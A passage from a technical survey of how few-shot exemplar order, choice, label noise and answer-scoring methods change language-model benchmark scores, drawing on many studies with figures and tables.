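Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, close to zero. The pattern of labels, such as two positive exemplars followed by two negative ones, did not predict success across models either. These results suggest that the models do not all have the same recency bias, since a shared bias should make the same orders good or bad for all of them.

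With one exemplar order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 51.6%. But averaged over all the exemplar sets and orders for film reviews, the smaller model scored higher, 74.5% to 66.8%. Both models saw the same exemplars, yet the interaction between model and exemplars was strong enough to reverse their ranking. Lu and colleagues chose an extreme case, but an evaluator who uses a single exemplar set could pick one like it without knowing.

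Some of these tasks are still sensitive to exemplar order in newer models. In *PLR*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) used labelled data to search for good orders, then tested the best order they found on separate questions. With 32 exemplars, one version of the search raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 79.2% to 86.8% on Subj, but only from 91.7% to 92.2% on film reviews. Luck in the search can't easily explain a gain as large as the one on Subj, because it was measured on new questions.

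### Ten sets in ten orders

The early papers demonstrated extreme effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured typical effects and compared reordering exemplars with swapping them. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano. For each task they drew ten exemplar sets, ran every set in ten orders, and scored each combination on the same 500 test questions. Each prompt contained 8 to 28 exemplars, depending on the task.

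To separate order from choice, they needed a way to put two different sets into "the same" order. They sorted each set alphabetically (in classification tasks by label first) and then applied the same ten rearrangements to every sorted set. The result is a table of accuracies a(i, j) for set i in order j, with M = 10 rows and P = 10 columns. From it they computed two averages of standard deviations (SD):

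Order sensitivity = (1/M) Σᵢ SD(a(i, 1), …, a(i, P))

Selection sensitivity = (1/P) Σⱼ SD(a(1, j), …, a(M, j))

Order sensitivity is the typical spread in scores when the same exemplars are reordered, and selection sensitivity is the typical spread when the exemplars change but the permutation applied to them does not. Across all models and tasks, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 points and selection sensitivity 2.25 points.

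| Task | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| New York Times topics | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| New York Times locations | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 1.7 | 2.2 |

If the scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 2 points means that the best and worst of ten random orders will on average be about 6 points apart. Some individual values are also much larger than the averages. Swapping exemplars moved Gemma-3 27B by 0.8 points on AG News but by 9.3 on MMLU, and Llama 3 8B had a selection sensitivity of 13.2 points on DBPedia. With these exceptions, larger models tended to be more stable. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to selection (2.0).

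Li and colleagues conclude that order can matter as much as the choice of exemplars. Part of this similarity comes from the design, as becomes clear when each accuracy is split into components:

a(i, j) = overall mean + effect of set i + effect of rearrangement j + interaction of i and j + noise

Both formulas include the interaction and the noise. In the maths tasks, a rearrangement is an instruction such as "put the alphabetically third exemplar first", so there is little reason to expect the same effect on different sets. The effect of order must then be almost entirely interaction, which selection sensitivity also includes. On GSM8K, the difference of the squares, 2.20² − 1.39², corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for the choice of exemplars itself. In classification, a rearrangement also fixes the order of the labels, so it can have a consistent effect across sets.

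If a model samples its answers at random, both sensitivities also include run-to-run noise. Li and colleagues did not report reruns of identical prompts, so their figures for such a model are upper estimates of the exemplar effect.

Some of the order effects are systematic. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on 1,000 development questions, picked the best one, and tested it on the 500 test questions. On DBPedia, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% over all orders and reached 63.7% with the chosen one. On GSM8K, the same model rose only from 65.8% to 66.9%, although the best order on the test questions gave 69.6%. Much of the apparent advantage of the best GSM8K order therefore did not carry over to other questions.

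Good orders did not transfer between datasets. The best rearrangement from GSM8K averaged 14.5% on MATH over nine models, compared with 14.8% for an average order and 18.8% for the best one. In the opposite direction, the transferred order matched the average order at 40.0%. This finding is limited because the two orders share only their alphabetical positions. A rule based on content, such as putting easy exemplars before hard ones, might still work on both datasets. But an evaluator can't assume that an order validated on one benchmark suits another.

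### More exemplars, and more similar ones

Using so many exemplars that no single one matters much seems to reduce the effect of reordering in classification, but not in reasoning tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same exemplars in five random orders. In classification, accuracy varied little between orders when the prompt held many exemplars, which agrees with earlier work. In reasoning tasks, where each exemplar included a worked solution, the variation grew with the number of exemplars.

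The analysis was repeated with new exemplars. The table gives the standard deviation, in points, across five orderings of the exemplars for two kinds of MATH problems.

| Model and task | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 90 (geometry) or 128 (number theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
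| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The growth is steady only for Qwen2.5 14B, and there is none for Qwen3 14B. The estimates are also very rough because they use only five orders. With that few, a measured standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value between about 0.6 and 2.9. It is safer to conclude that adding exemplars doesn't reliably remove order effects in reasoning tasks. Whether it makes them larger probably depends on the model.

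Chung and colleagues also ranked the available exemplars by how similar their questions were to each test question, and used either the most similar or the least similar ones. On BANKING77, where the model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories, similar exemplars worked better. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, they worked worse than both dissimilar exemplars and an unselected set.

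Their proposed explanation is that similar messages to a bank usually belong in the same category, but similar maths problems may need different methods. In one example, the test question is about a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The most similar exemplar also has right-angled triangles, but its solution uses the fixed side ratios of a triangle with a 60° angle, which are useless for the test question, so a model that copies the method will go wrong.

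This matters for comparing evaluations because a system that retrieves exemplars gives each test question its own set. A question can then be hard because of its content or because the retrieved exemplars mislead the model, and separating the two causes requires running the question with other exemplars.

Even the wording of a worked solution can favour one model over another. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B scored 88.5% with 128 number theory exemplars when it had written the solutions itself, but 81.2% when the stronger Qwen3 14B had written them. With 16 exemplars, it scored higher with Qwen3 14B's solutions (86.3%) than with its own (83.6%). An evaluator who takes all the solutions from one developer's model may therefore help or hurt that developer's results.

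### Curated and random swaps

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, reports a more reassuring result. It prescribes five exemplars per task, which Gu and colleagues selected by hand for quality and a balanced mix of answers. To test how much this choice mattered, they replaced three of the five with new ones that followed the same rules, and ran five models on three multiple-choice tests.

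The scores changed by 0.8 points on average, and by 2.6 points in the largest case, which was Llama 2 7B on a set of science questions. The average selection sensitivity of Li and colleagues implies a typical change of about 2.5 points between two random sets. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ and two of the five exemplars stayed in place, but it suggests that curation helps.

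The biases that Zhao and colleagues describe give a reason for this. If five exemplars are drawn at random from questions whose answers are evenly spread over A, B, C and D, at least one letter is missing 77% of the time, and some sets contain the same letter four or five times. With four exemplars and two labels, a random draw is unbalanced 62.5% of the time. Gu and colleagues expected larger differences from random exemplars for this reason, and because training data contain some faulty questions.

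Stability under curated swaps indicates only that another careful evaluator who followed the same rules would have reported nearly the same score. A random set with four A's and one B is also an admissible perturbation, but the OLMES test does not measure its effect.

### No exemplars at all

Zero-shot prompts avoid the choice of exemplars, and strong models may lose little accuracy without them. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared zero-shot prompts with up to about eight worked exemplars on GSM8K and MATH. At first the exemplars seemed to help on GSM8K. However, the scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer, while the zero-shot instruction was to put the answer in a box, and some models wrote other numbers after the box. Once Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box, zero-shot prompts did as well as few-shot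 prompts or better for most of the stronger models. None of seven ways of selecting exemplars consistently changed this result.

They conclude that exemplars mainly show strong models the expected answer format. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still solved more problems with exemplars, even after the correction. The gap between a weak and a strong model is therefore larger in a zero-shot test than in a few-shot test, so progress measured by that gap depends on the number of exemplars.

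The finding applies to short prompts. Chung and colleagues gave models many more worked solutions, and the geometry score of Qwen3 14B, which reasons at length before it answers, rose from 66.2% with 16 exemplars to 73.1% with 128. Given enough exemplars, strong models can evidently use them for more than the format.

Outside mathematics, exemplars have mixed effects. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), which tests models on images from materials science, 16 exemplars raised GPT-4o's score on one group of questions from 52.2% to 73.5%, but the benefit varied greatly between models. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in scenarios with altered real-world rules, exemplars consistently lowered accuracy for models with and without extended reasoning. The paper's only explanation is a guess that the models were unfamiliar with the prompting technique.

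Even a single exemplar requires a choice of label. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) found that this choice significantly affected the accuracy of most of the five small models they tested. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and they did best when the exemplar showed a case where it does. A few exemplars that covered every label worked about as well as a larger number. Zhao and colleagues often saw a similar effect in GPT-3, where adding a first exemplar lowered accuracy because the model kept repeating that exemplar's label, an instance of majority label bias.

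### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues could not afford to test the leading commercial models, and only a few studies from 2026 have done so. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports a small check on Google's Gemini Pro and Flash. Reordering the exemplars flipped at most 0.5% of the results on 200 GSM8K questions, but 32% to 54% on 156 programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. The proposed explanation is that a maths problem has one correct answer, while many programs can solve a programming task. If so, many of the flips may be from one working program to another, and the pass rate could be much more stable than the flip rate suggests.

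Chung and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same exemplars in two designed orders. They represented each exemplar as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Both orders kept similar exemplars near each other, but one moved smoothly from topic to topic and the other made sharp turns.

| Task and order | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, smooth | 80.4% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
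| Geometry, sharp turns | 72.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 74.5% |
| Number theory, smooth | 88.1% | 91.5% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| Number theory, sharp turns | 85.7% | 89.6% | 86.5% | 88.1% |

With 16 geometry exemplars, order made a difference of almost 8 points. These are single scores for orders built to differ, so the difference includes run-to-run noise and probably exaggerates the effect of a random reordering. It still shows that exemplar order can affect a strong reasoning model. The gap on geometry nearly disappears with 64 or more exemplars, whereas Chung and colleagues found that it grew elsewhere. On number theory, the gap stays between 2 and 3 points.

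*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) tests models on classifying German texts that may contain criminal defamation. It measures success with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all categories equally. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 with a minimal zero-shot prompt and 0.716 with a more explicit prompt and exemplars similar to the test text. Because the instructions and the exemplars changed together, the result can't show how much the exemplars contributed. Among the open models, exemplar order mattered more when the exemplars contained equal numbers from each category. This interaction between order and category balance was strong in Qwen3.5 9B and negligible in two Gemma 4 models.

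Order does not always matter much. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a program that learns to pick eight good exemplars for a model that reads images. Shuffling the eight barely changed performance, which suggests that order can be unimportant when the exemplars are well chosen, at least in that task.

### What total scores can show about invariance

Almost all of these experiments report only the share of correct answers. That share can show that something changed with the exemplars, but usually not which level of invariance failed.

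| Pattern in the totals | Possible explanations | Data that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All models gain or lose alike | Scalar invariance fails, or all effective traits change together | Answers to anchor items |
| Gaps between models shrink, but the ranking stays | Metric invariance fails, scores are close to 0% or 100%, or the weaker models gain real ability | Each item's discrimination under each exemplar set |
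| Models swap ranks | Effective traits change for some models, or configural invariance fails | Answers sorted by the correct label |
| Totals stay the same | Invariance holds, or changes in different items cancel out | Answers to individual items |

Configural invariance appears in the third row because of the label biases. If models differ in how readily they copy the last label, their answers depend on that tendency as well as on the trait the test is meant to measure, but only under exemplar sets that trigger the copying. Lu and colleagues' rankings of exemplar orders fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that understands the task less well with some orders. Zhao and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations, because they looked at the predicted probabilities and found that the model could still tell the reviews apart.

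The standard deviations reported by Li and colleagues do not show whether model rankings stay the same when the exemplars change. If two models each have a selection sensitivity of 2.25 points and their scores rise and fall together, the gap between them never changes. If their scores vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and a model that is truly 3 points better will score lower than the other on about one exemplar set in six. Because the variation in the gap depends on the correlation between the models' scores, an evaluator who wants to defend a ranking has to report each model's score on each set and not just the spread.

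## Noisy and wrong exemplars

Reordering or swapping exemplars usually leaves them all correct, but adding noise may not. The noise can be superficial, such as typos and stray spaces, or it can be a wrong answer, or faulty reasoning followed by a right answer. Researchers have studied wrong answers the most, and their early results seemed to contradict each other.

### Random labels and flipped labels

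In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave each exemplar a random label. They tested six language models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 exemplars per prompt. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. Replacing the exemplar texts with sentences from an unrelated source often had a larger effect, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars help mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text and the format.

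Random labels are a mild form of corruption because, in a task with two labels, about half are correct by chance and the wrong ones follow no consistent alternative rule.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over many datasets hide large differences. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J scored 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. For each of 17 datasets, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy from the percentage of correct labels. The average slope in their own set-up was as high as 0.31, so accuracy fell by about 31 points when all labels were wrong instead of correct. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, and the low ones came mostly from datasets on which the models did poorly even with correct labels. A model that learns nothing from its exemplars can't be misled by them,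 so a stable score under wrong labels may mean that the model failed to learn from the exemplars.

Wrong labels can also change the label balance. If most exemplars are labelled "not hateful", flipping every label makes "hateful" the majority, and majority label bias then pushes the model's answers towards it. When Yoo and colleagues used balanced exemplars on imbalanced datasets, the slope fell but was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so balance explains only part of the effect. To separate the effect of wrong labels from that of balance, an evaluator can swap the labels of one positive and one negative exemplar, which adds two errors and leaves the balance unchanged.

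Larger models followed wrong labels more closely than small ones. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the exemplar labels in six two-label tasks. The accuracy of small models changed little. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when they flipped every label, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model has to recognise the right label and give the other one to be wrong that consistently.

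When the exemplars' labels are flipped but the answer key is not, a model that guesses would outscore text-davinci-002. Under the two-parameter item response model, an AI model that follows the flipped labels perfectly matches the original answer key with probability 1 − P, where P is its probability of doing so with correct exemplars. The log-odds become −a(θ − β), so the discrimination is negative and greater ability leads to a lower score. The items still measure ability, but the answer key no longer fits the task in the prompt.

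Training also affects how much a model follows flipped labels. Wei and colleagues found that scores for Google's PaLM models fell to as little as 31%, while scores for versions with instruction tuning (extra training on tasks phrased as instructions) did not fall clearly below 50%. Symbol tuning, which trains models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols, restored the ability to follow flipped labels (*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, 2023). Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get very different scores with the same flipped exemplars.

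When exemplar labels are flipped, smaller models can fail to follow either the true labels or the flipped ones consistently. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film reviews fell from 92.5% with eight correct exemplars to 47.4% with eight flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped meanings, and cites an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so it is zero by definition.

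The accuracies are more informative, especially for tasks with more than two labels. On news topics, the same model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the altered labels. The remaining 35% matched neither set of labels, which looks more like confusion than a switch to another task. Scoring the answers against both the true and altered labels lets an evaluator distinguish confusion from a task switch.

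### A single wrong exemplar

An evaluation is more likely to contain one mistake than a complete set of flipped labels. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied such mistakes in tasks where the model has to infer a rule from the exemplars. In one task, an unknown symbol stands for an arithmetic operation such as addition, and a single corrupted exemplar treats it as another, such as multiplication. Across two tasks and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one corrupted exemplar lowered scores by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Scores fell even when seven of the eight exemplars were correct.

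When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B used the corrupted operation in 81% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 71%. A person who sees seven sums and one product would probably treat the product as a mistake, so a change of task doesn't justify the models' wrong answers.

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) tested a model with eight exemplars of a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. Changing one or two numbers in a single exemplar lowered the model's performance substantially, and a warning about noisy exemplars helped only partly. People given noisy exemplars also did worse, but their relative loss was smaller. With so few exemplars, an error can leave the rule ambiguous, so only the part of the model's loss that exceeds the human loss is good evidence of a weakness in the model.

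### Eight labels that are all the same

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tests what happens when every exemplar has the same label. It covers six base models without instruction tuning, ranging from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, a model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". The prompt contains eight exemplars, and in the critical condition all eight have the label opposite to the right answer. A response counts as correct if the model gives the right label a higher probability than the wrong one.

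| Model | All eight labels opposite to the right answer | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Three of the models also scored below 15% on each of the sentiment, temperature and size tests. These scores count only items whose correct answer is the label missing from the exemplars. A model that always outputs "cat" would score 50% on an ordinary test with equal numbers of cats and dogs, because it would get every cat item right.

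Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. Liu describes this as a threshold, but the position of the one remaining "dog" probably matters too. In another test, a single correct exemplar placed last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same exemplar placed first had no effect. The 42% may therefore be an average over prompts where "dog" came late and prompts where it came early.

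Liu proposes that the models treat the labels in the exemplars as the complete list of possible answers. To test this, Liu replaced the labels with a mix of five nonsense words: foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog". No single label dominated the prompt, so copying a repeated word can't explain the result.

The low probability of "dog" is weaker evidence than it seems. In a version of the test with four animals, three models gave the right label a probability of at most 0.2% even without exemplars, yet that label was still more probable than the other three on at least 80% of items. Leaving a label out of the exemplars makes it less likely as an answer but doesn't always exclude it, which counts against a strict reading of the proposal. When the exemplars in the same test used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B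 and Qwen3-8B still identified 44% and 46% of the dogs, although Pythia-1B identified only 1%.

An ordinary bias towards the majority label may explain much of the effect in the main task. When Liu applied the "N/A" correction of Zhao and colleagues to Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from 0% to 60%. The same model averaged only 56% with balanced labels in the main comparison, so there may be little left to explain, although Liu treats the remaining 40 points as proof of a separate effect.

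The models evidently still contained the relevant knowledge. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the right answer almost every time, and later layers reversed this. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced part of the activity in three layers with the activity from a balanced prompt, which raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced prompt's 0.443. A score of 0% is therefore not evidence that the model can't tell dogs from cats.

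Two instruction-tuned models had gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and uniform labels when prompted in plain text. In chat format, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a gap of only 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favoured the right answer more strongly with uniform labels than with balanced ones. The effect could be much smaller in ordinary tests of chat models, but two small models are too few to establish that.

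### Faulty reasoning before a right answer

Several early studies found that the worked steps in an exemplar hardly need to make sense. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), invalid steps lowered the five reported scores by 0.8 to 9 points. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, exemplars with illogical steps worked nearly as well as valid ones and better than exemplars with answers only. The scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 also barely changed in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023). These results fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that worked exemplars mainly show strong models the answer format.

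Later studies found larger losses. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) reported that inaccurate steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.2% to 40.4%, depending on the test. Irrelevant steps lowered it by 1.4% to 19.8%.

The number of exemplars may explain some of the disagreement. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, corrupted either the steps or the final answers of worked exemplars. On GSM8K, they corrupted the steps by swapping plus with minus and multiplication with division, but kept the final answers correct. Neither kind of error made much difference with four or five exemplars, but with 40, each roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates.

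On a yes-or-no task about coin flips, exemplars with wrong answers made the models reverse their own answers, but exemplars with faulty reasoning steps had little effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that with so few possible answers, a model can link questions to answers without using the steps. An evaluator who finds that five faulty exemplars do no harm therefore can't assume the same for 40 exemplars or for a different kind of task.

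### Surface noise and correct exemplars that mislead

There is less evidence on surface noise in exemplars. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, added typos, synonyms or repeated sentences to some or all of eight exemplars, and changed the test questions in the same way. Accuracy generally rose with the number of noisy exemplars, by 3.5 points on average for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K when all eight had noise other than typos. Noisy exemplars apparently prepared the models for noisy questions, but typos did not produce this gain. Because the test questions were noisy too, the experiment can't show how typos in the exemplars affect answers to clean questions.

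Even correct exemplars can lower a score. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to reverse their meaning, for example by changing "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" that it is, and updated the labels to match. Each exemplar came with an explicit instruction to judge sentiment. When all 32 exemplars were edited reviews, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

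Replacing exemplar texts with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" did much less harm, so general disruption of the prompt can't explain the losses. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversal of meaning as part of the rule and applied it to reviews that had no reversal.

### A test of admissibility

Qiu and colleagues give a formal condition for a change that preserves the task. If g is the rule that assigns the correct answer to each input, an altered exemplar with input x̃ and answer ỹ must satisfy

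ỹ = g(x̃)

Because this condition applies to each exemplar separately, it is both too strict and too lenient for deciding whether a change is admissible. It rules out a prompt with one obvious mistake even though the task may still be clear, and it allows eight correct exemplars all labeled "cat", which don't show that "dog" is a possible answer.

Under a better criterion, a change is admissible if a competent reader who sees the whole prompt (the instruction, the altered exemplars and the test question) would still give the answer in the key.

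| Change to the exemplars | Would a competent reader still give the same answer? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Typos that leave the words readable | Yes | Yes |
| One wrong label in eight, with a clear instruction | Yes, the reader would take it for a mistake | Yes |
| One wrong exemplar in eight, where the reader must infer the rule | Probably, if the other seven fit one simple rule | Only after a check with people |
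| All labels flipped | Uncertain, because the instruction and the exemplars conflict | No |
| Correct but unbalanced labels, with an instruction that lists every label | Yes | Yes |
| Correct labels that are all the same, with no instruction | Uncertain, because the reader may not know the other labels | No |
| Faulty steps before right answers | Yes, if only the final answer counts | Yes |

Under this test, the collapse of text-davinci-002 with flipped labels doesn't count against the measure, since the model followed its exemplars. The losses in the edited film reviews do count, because a reader would have no trouble with those prompts. Liu's uniform labels are a harder case. If a prompt contains only descriptions and labels, and some descriptions labelled "cat" clearly fit a dog, a reader could reasonably infer that the answer is always "cat". An instruction to choose between "dog" and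 "cat" would make the prompt less ambiguous.

Evaluators can run the test on people instead of guessing how they would answer. A sample of questions is enough because the same exemplars precede many test questions. Participants need to know the subject, and each should see only one version of the prompt so that they can't compare the two. If the group that sees the altered exemplars gives the same answers as the group that sees the originals, the change is admissible. If many people in the first group follow the pattern in the altered exemplars instead, the task has changed for people too.

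A human standard suits base models less well, because they are trained to predict likely text rather than to give helpful answers. After eight lines that end in "cat", another "cat" may well be the most likely continuation, even if a person would answer "dog". But an evaluator who reports the score as knowledge of animals is assuming the human interpretation of the task, and has to show that the prompt leads the model to the same interpretation.

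## How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

If new exemplars change how a model words its answers, a rigid scoring method can show a change in ability where there was none. Some of the sensitivity that researchers attribute to models may therefore come from the scoring.

### Probabilities, rules and judges

Many multiple-choice tests never let the model write a reply. The evaluator computes how probable the model considers each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one as the answer. If x is the prompt and option y consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₗ, the log-likelihood of the option is

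L(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Each extra token lowers an option's summed log-probability, which puts long options at a disadvantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test with three options per question, corrects for length. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens is one way to do this, and it can change which option is chosen. For example, a one-token option with probability 0.2 beats a four-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.5, because 0.5⁴ is only about 0.06, but it loses when the score is averaged over tokens. Probabilities were not available for the closed models in that study, so they were scored on written answers, a different method from the one used for the open models.

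When the model writes a reply, a program can search it for a pattern, such as a letter in parentheses. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses six such patterns and sends any reply that matches none of them to another language model. If that model can't identify an answer either, the benchmark excludes the question from the accuracy calculation instead of counting it as wrong, and reports how many it excluded. This is fairer to a model that formats its answers unusually, but it can inflate the score if the unreadable replies come mostly from hard questions.

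A judge model replaces the pattern. It receives the question, the reply and either the correct answer or a grading guide, and returns a verdict.

Scoring choices can matter more than most changes of exemplars. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same saved replies and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. It also scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on MMLU in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the very start of a chat reply and gave 21.1%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A chat model often starts its reply with a sentence or with its reasoning, and the letter probabilities at the start are then a poor indicator of its answer.

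Scoring can also change a ranking. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma 3 27B ranked above Qwen3 32B on MMLU when an extraction rule scored the answers, but below it when a judge model or human graders did. The report attributes this to models formatting their answers differently, such as in bold or in a box, so that no single rule captures every format.

### Exemplars that change only the format

Under an extraction rule, a model gets a point only if its reply is both correct and readable:

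P(point) = P(correct) × P(readable | correct)

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with or without exemplars. If the scoring rule can parse 70% of its correct replies without exemplars and 98% with them, its score rises from 56% to 78%. A model that always uses the expected format gains nothing from the same exemplars, so the scoring alone produces a model-by-exemplar interaction.

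Cheng and colleagues found that correcting the scoring for boxed answers removed most of the apparent benefit of exemplars on GSM8K. They also tested which part of an exemplar had helped under the uncorrected rule, replacing the questions and solutions with "xxx" but keeping the closing phrase "So the answer is". These exemplars still helped, though less than complete ones. When they removed the phrase too, scores fell back to the zero-shot level. The "xxx" exemplars contained no arithmetic to learn from, so their benefit must have come from the format.

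*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) divides up such gains in classification tasks by sorting replies into those that name no valid label, those that name a valid label in the wrong format, and those that name one in the right format. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 25 replies name a valid label in the wrong format when there are no exemplars. With exemplars, every reply has the right format, and 20 of those 25 are correct. Among the other 75, six answers change from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The total gain is 22 points, of which the method attributes 20 to format and two to "discrimination", a better choice between labels. The 20 may be too high, because some of the badly formatted replies may have named the wrong label. Rescoring those replies with a rule that accepts either format would show how many did.

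Better extraction doesn't always remove the effect of exemplars. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models classify 200 news articles with zero to eight exemplars. They found that their first extraction rule had missed so many valid replies from Llama 3.3 70B that correcting it raised some scores by up to 206%. With the corrected rule, the model's macro F1 was still 0.907 without exemplars, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 with none, 0.865 with one and 0.553 with eight. The sample is small, but extraction errors are unlikely to explain all of these swings, since the new rule reportedly extracted an answer from almost every reply.

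The position of the exemplars in the prompt can matter as much as their content. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) scored 15 small chat models by the probabilities of the option letters. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, adding two exemplars to the message that contained the test question lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%. With the same exemplars as earlier turns of the conversation, the model scored about 89%. The loss also depended on the wording of the instruction. It was 10 to 12 points with three wordings and 51 points with the fourth.

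| Condition | Llama 3.2 3B, fourth wording | Falcon3 3B, fourth wording |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 88.2% | 86.4% |
| Two exemplars in the same message | 36.6% | 87.6% |
| Same two exemplars as earlier turns | 89.5% | 88.2% |

Adding exemplars can change how models rank. Qwen2 1.5B trailed Llama 3.2 3B by 3.8 points without exemplars and led it by 16.6 points with two in the same message. Across four benchmarks, adding exemplars clearly reversed the order of 16 of 270 pairs of models, and Llama 3.2 3B was in 15 of them. Li and Ni attribute Llama's poor result with exemplars to the evaluation set-up. The models never wrote out their answers, so Llama might have answered correctly if it had written them.

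### Twelve templates and two kinds of scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts would remain under better scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates, meaning the fixed text around the question, differed in the instruction, in whether letters or numbers marked the options, and in the requested form of the answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". For multiple-choice tests, they compared scoring by option probabilities with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the reply matched it.

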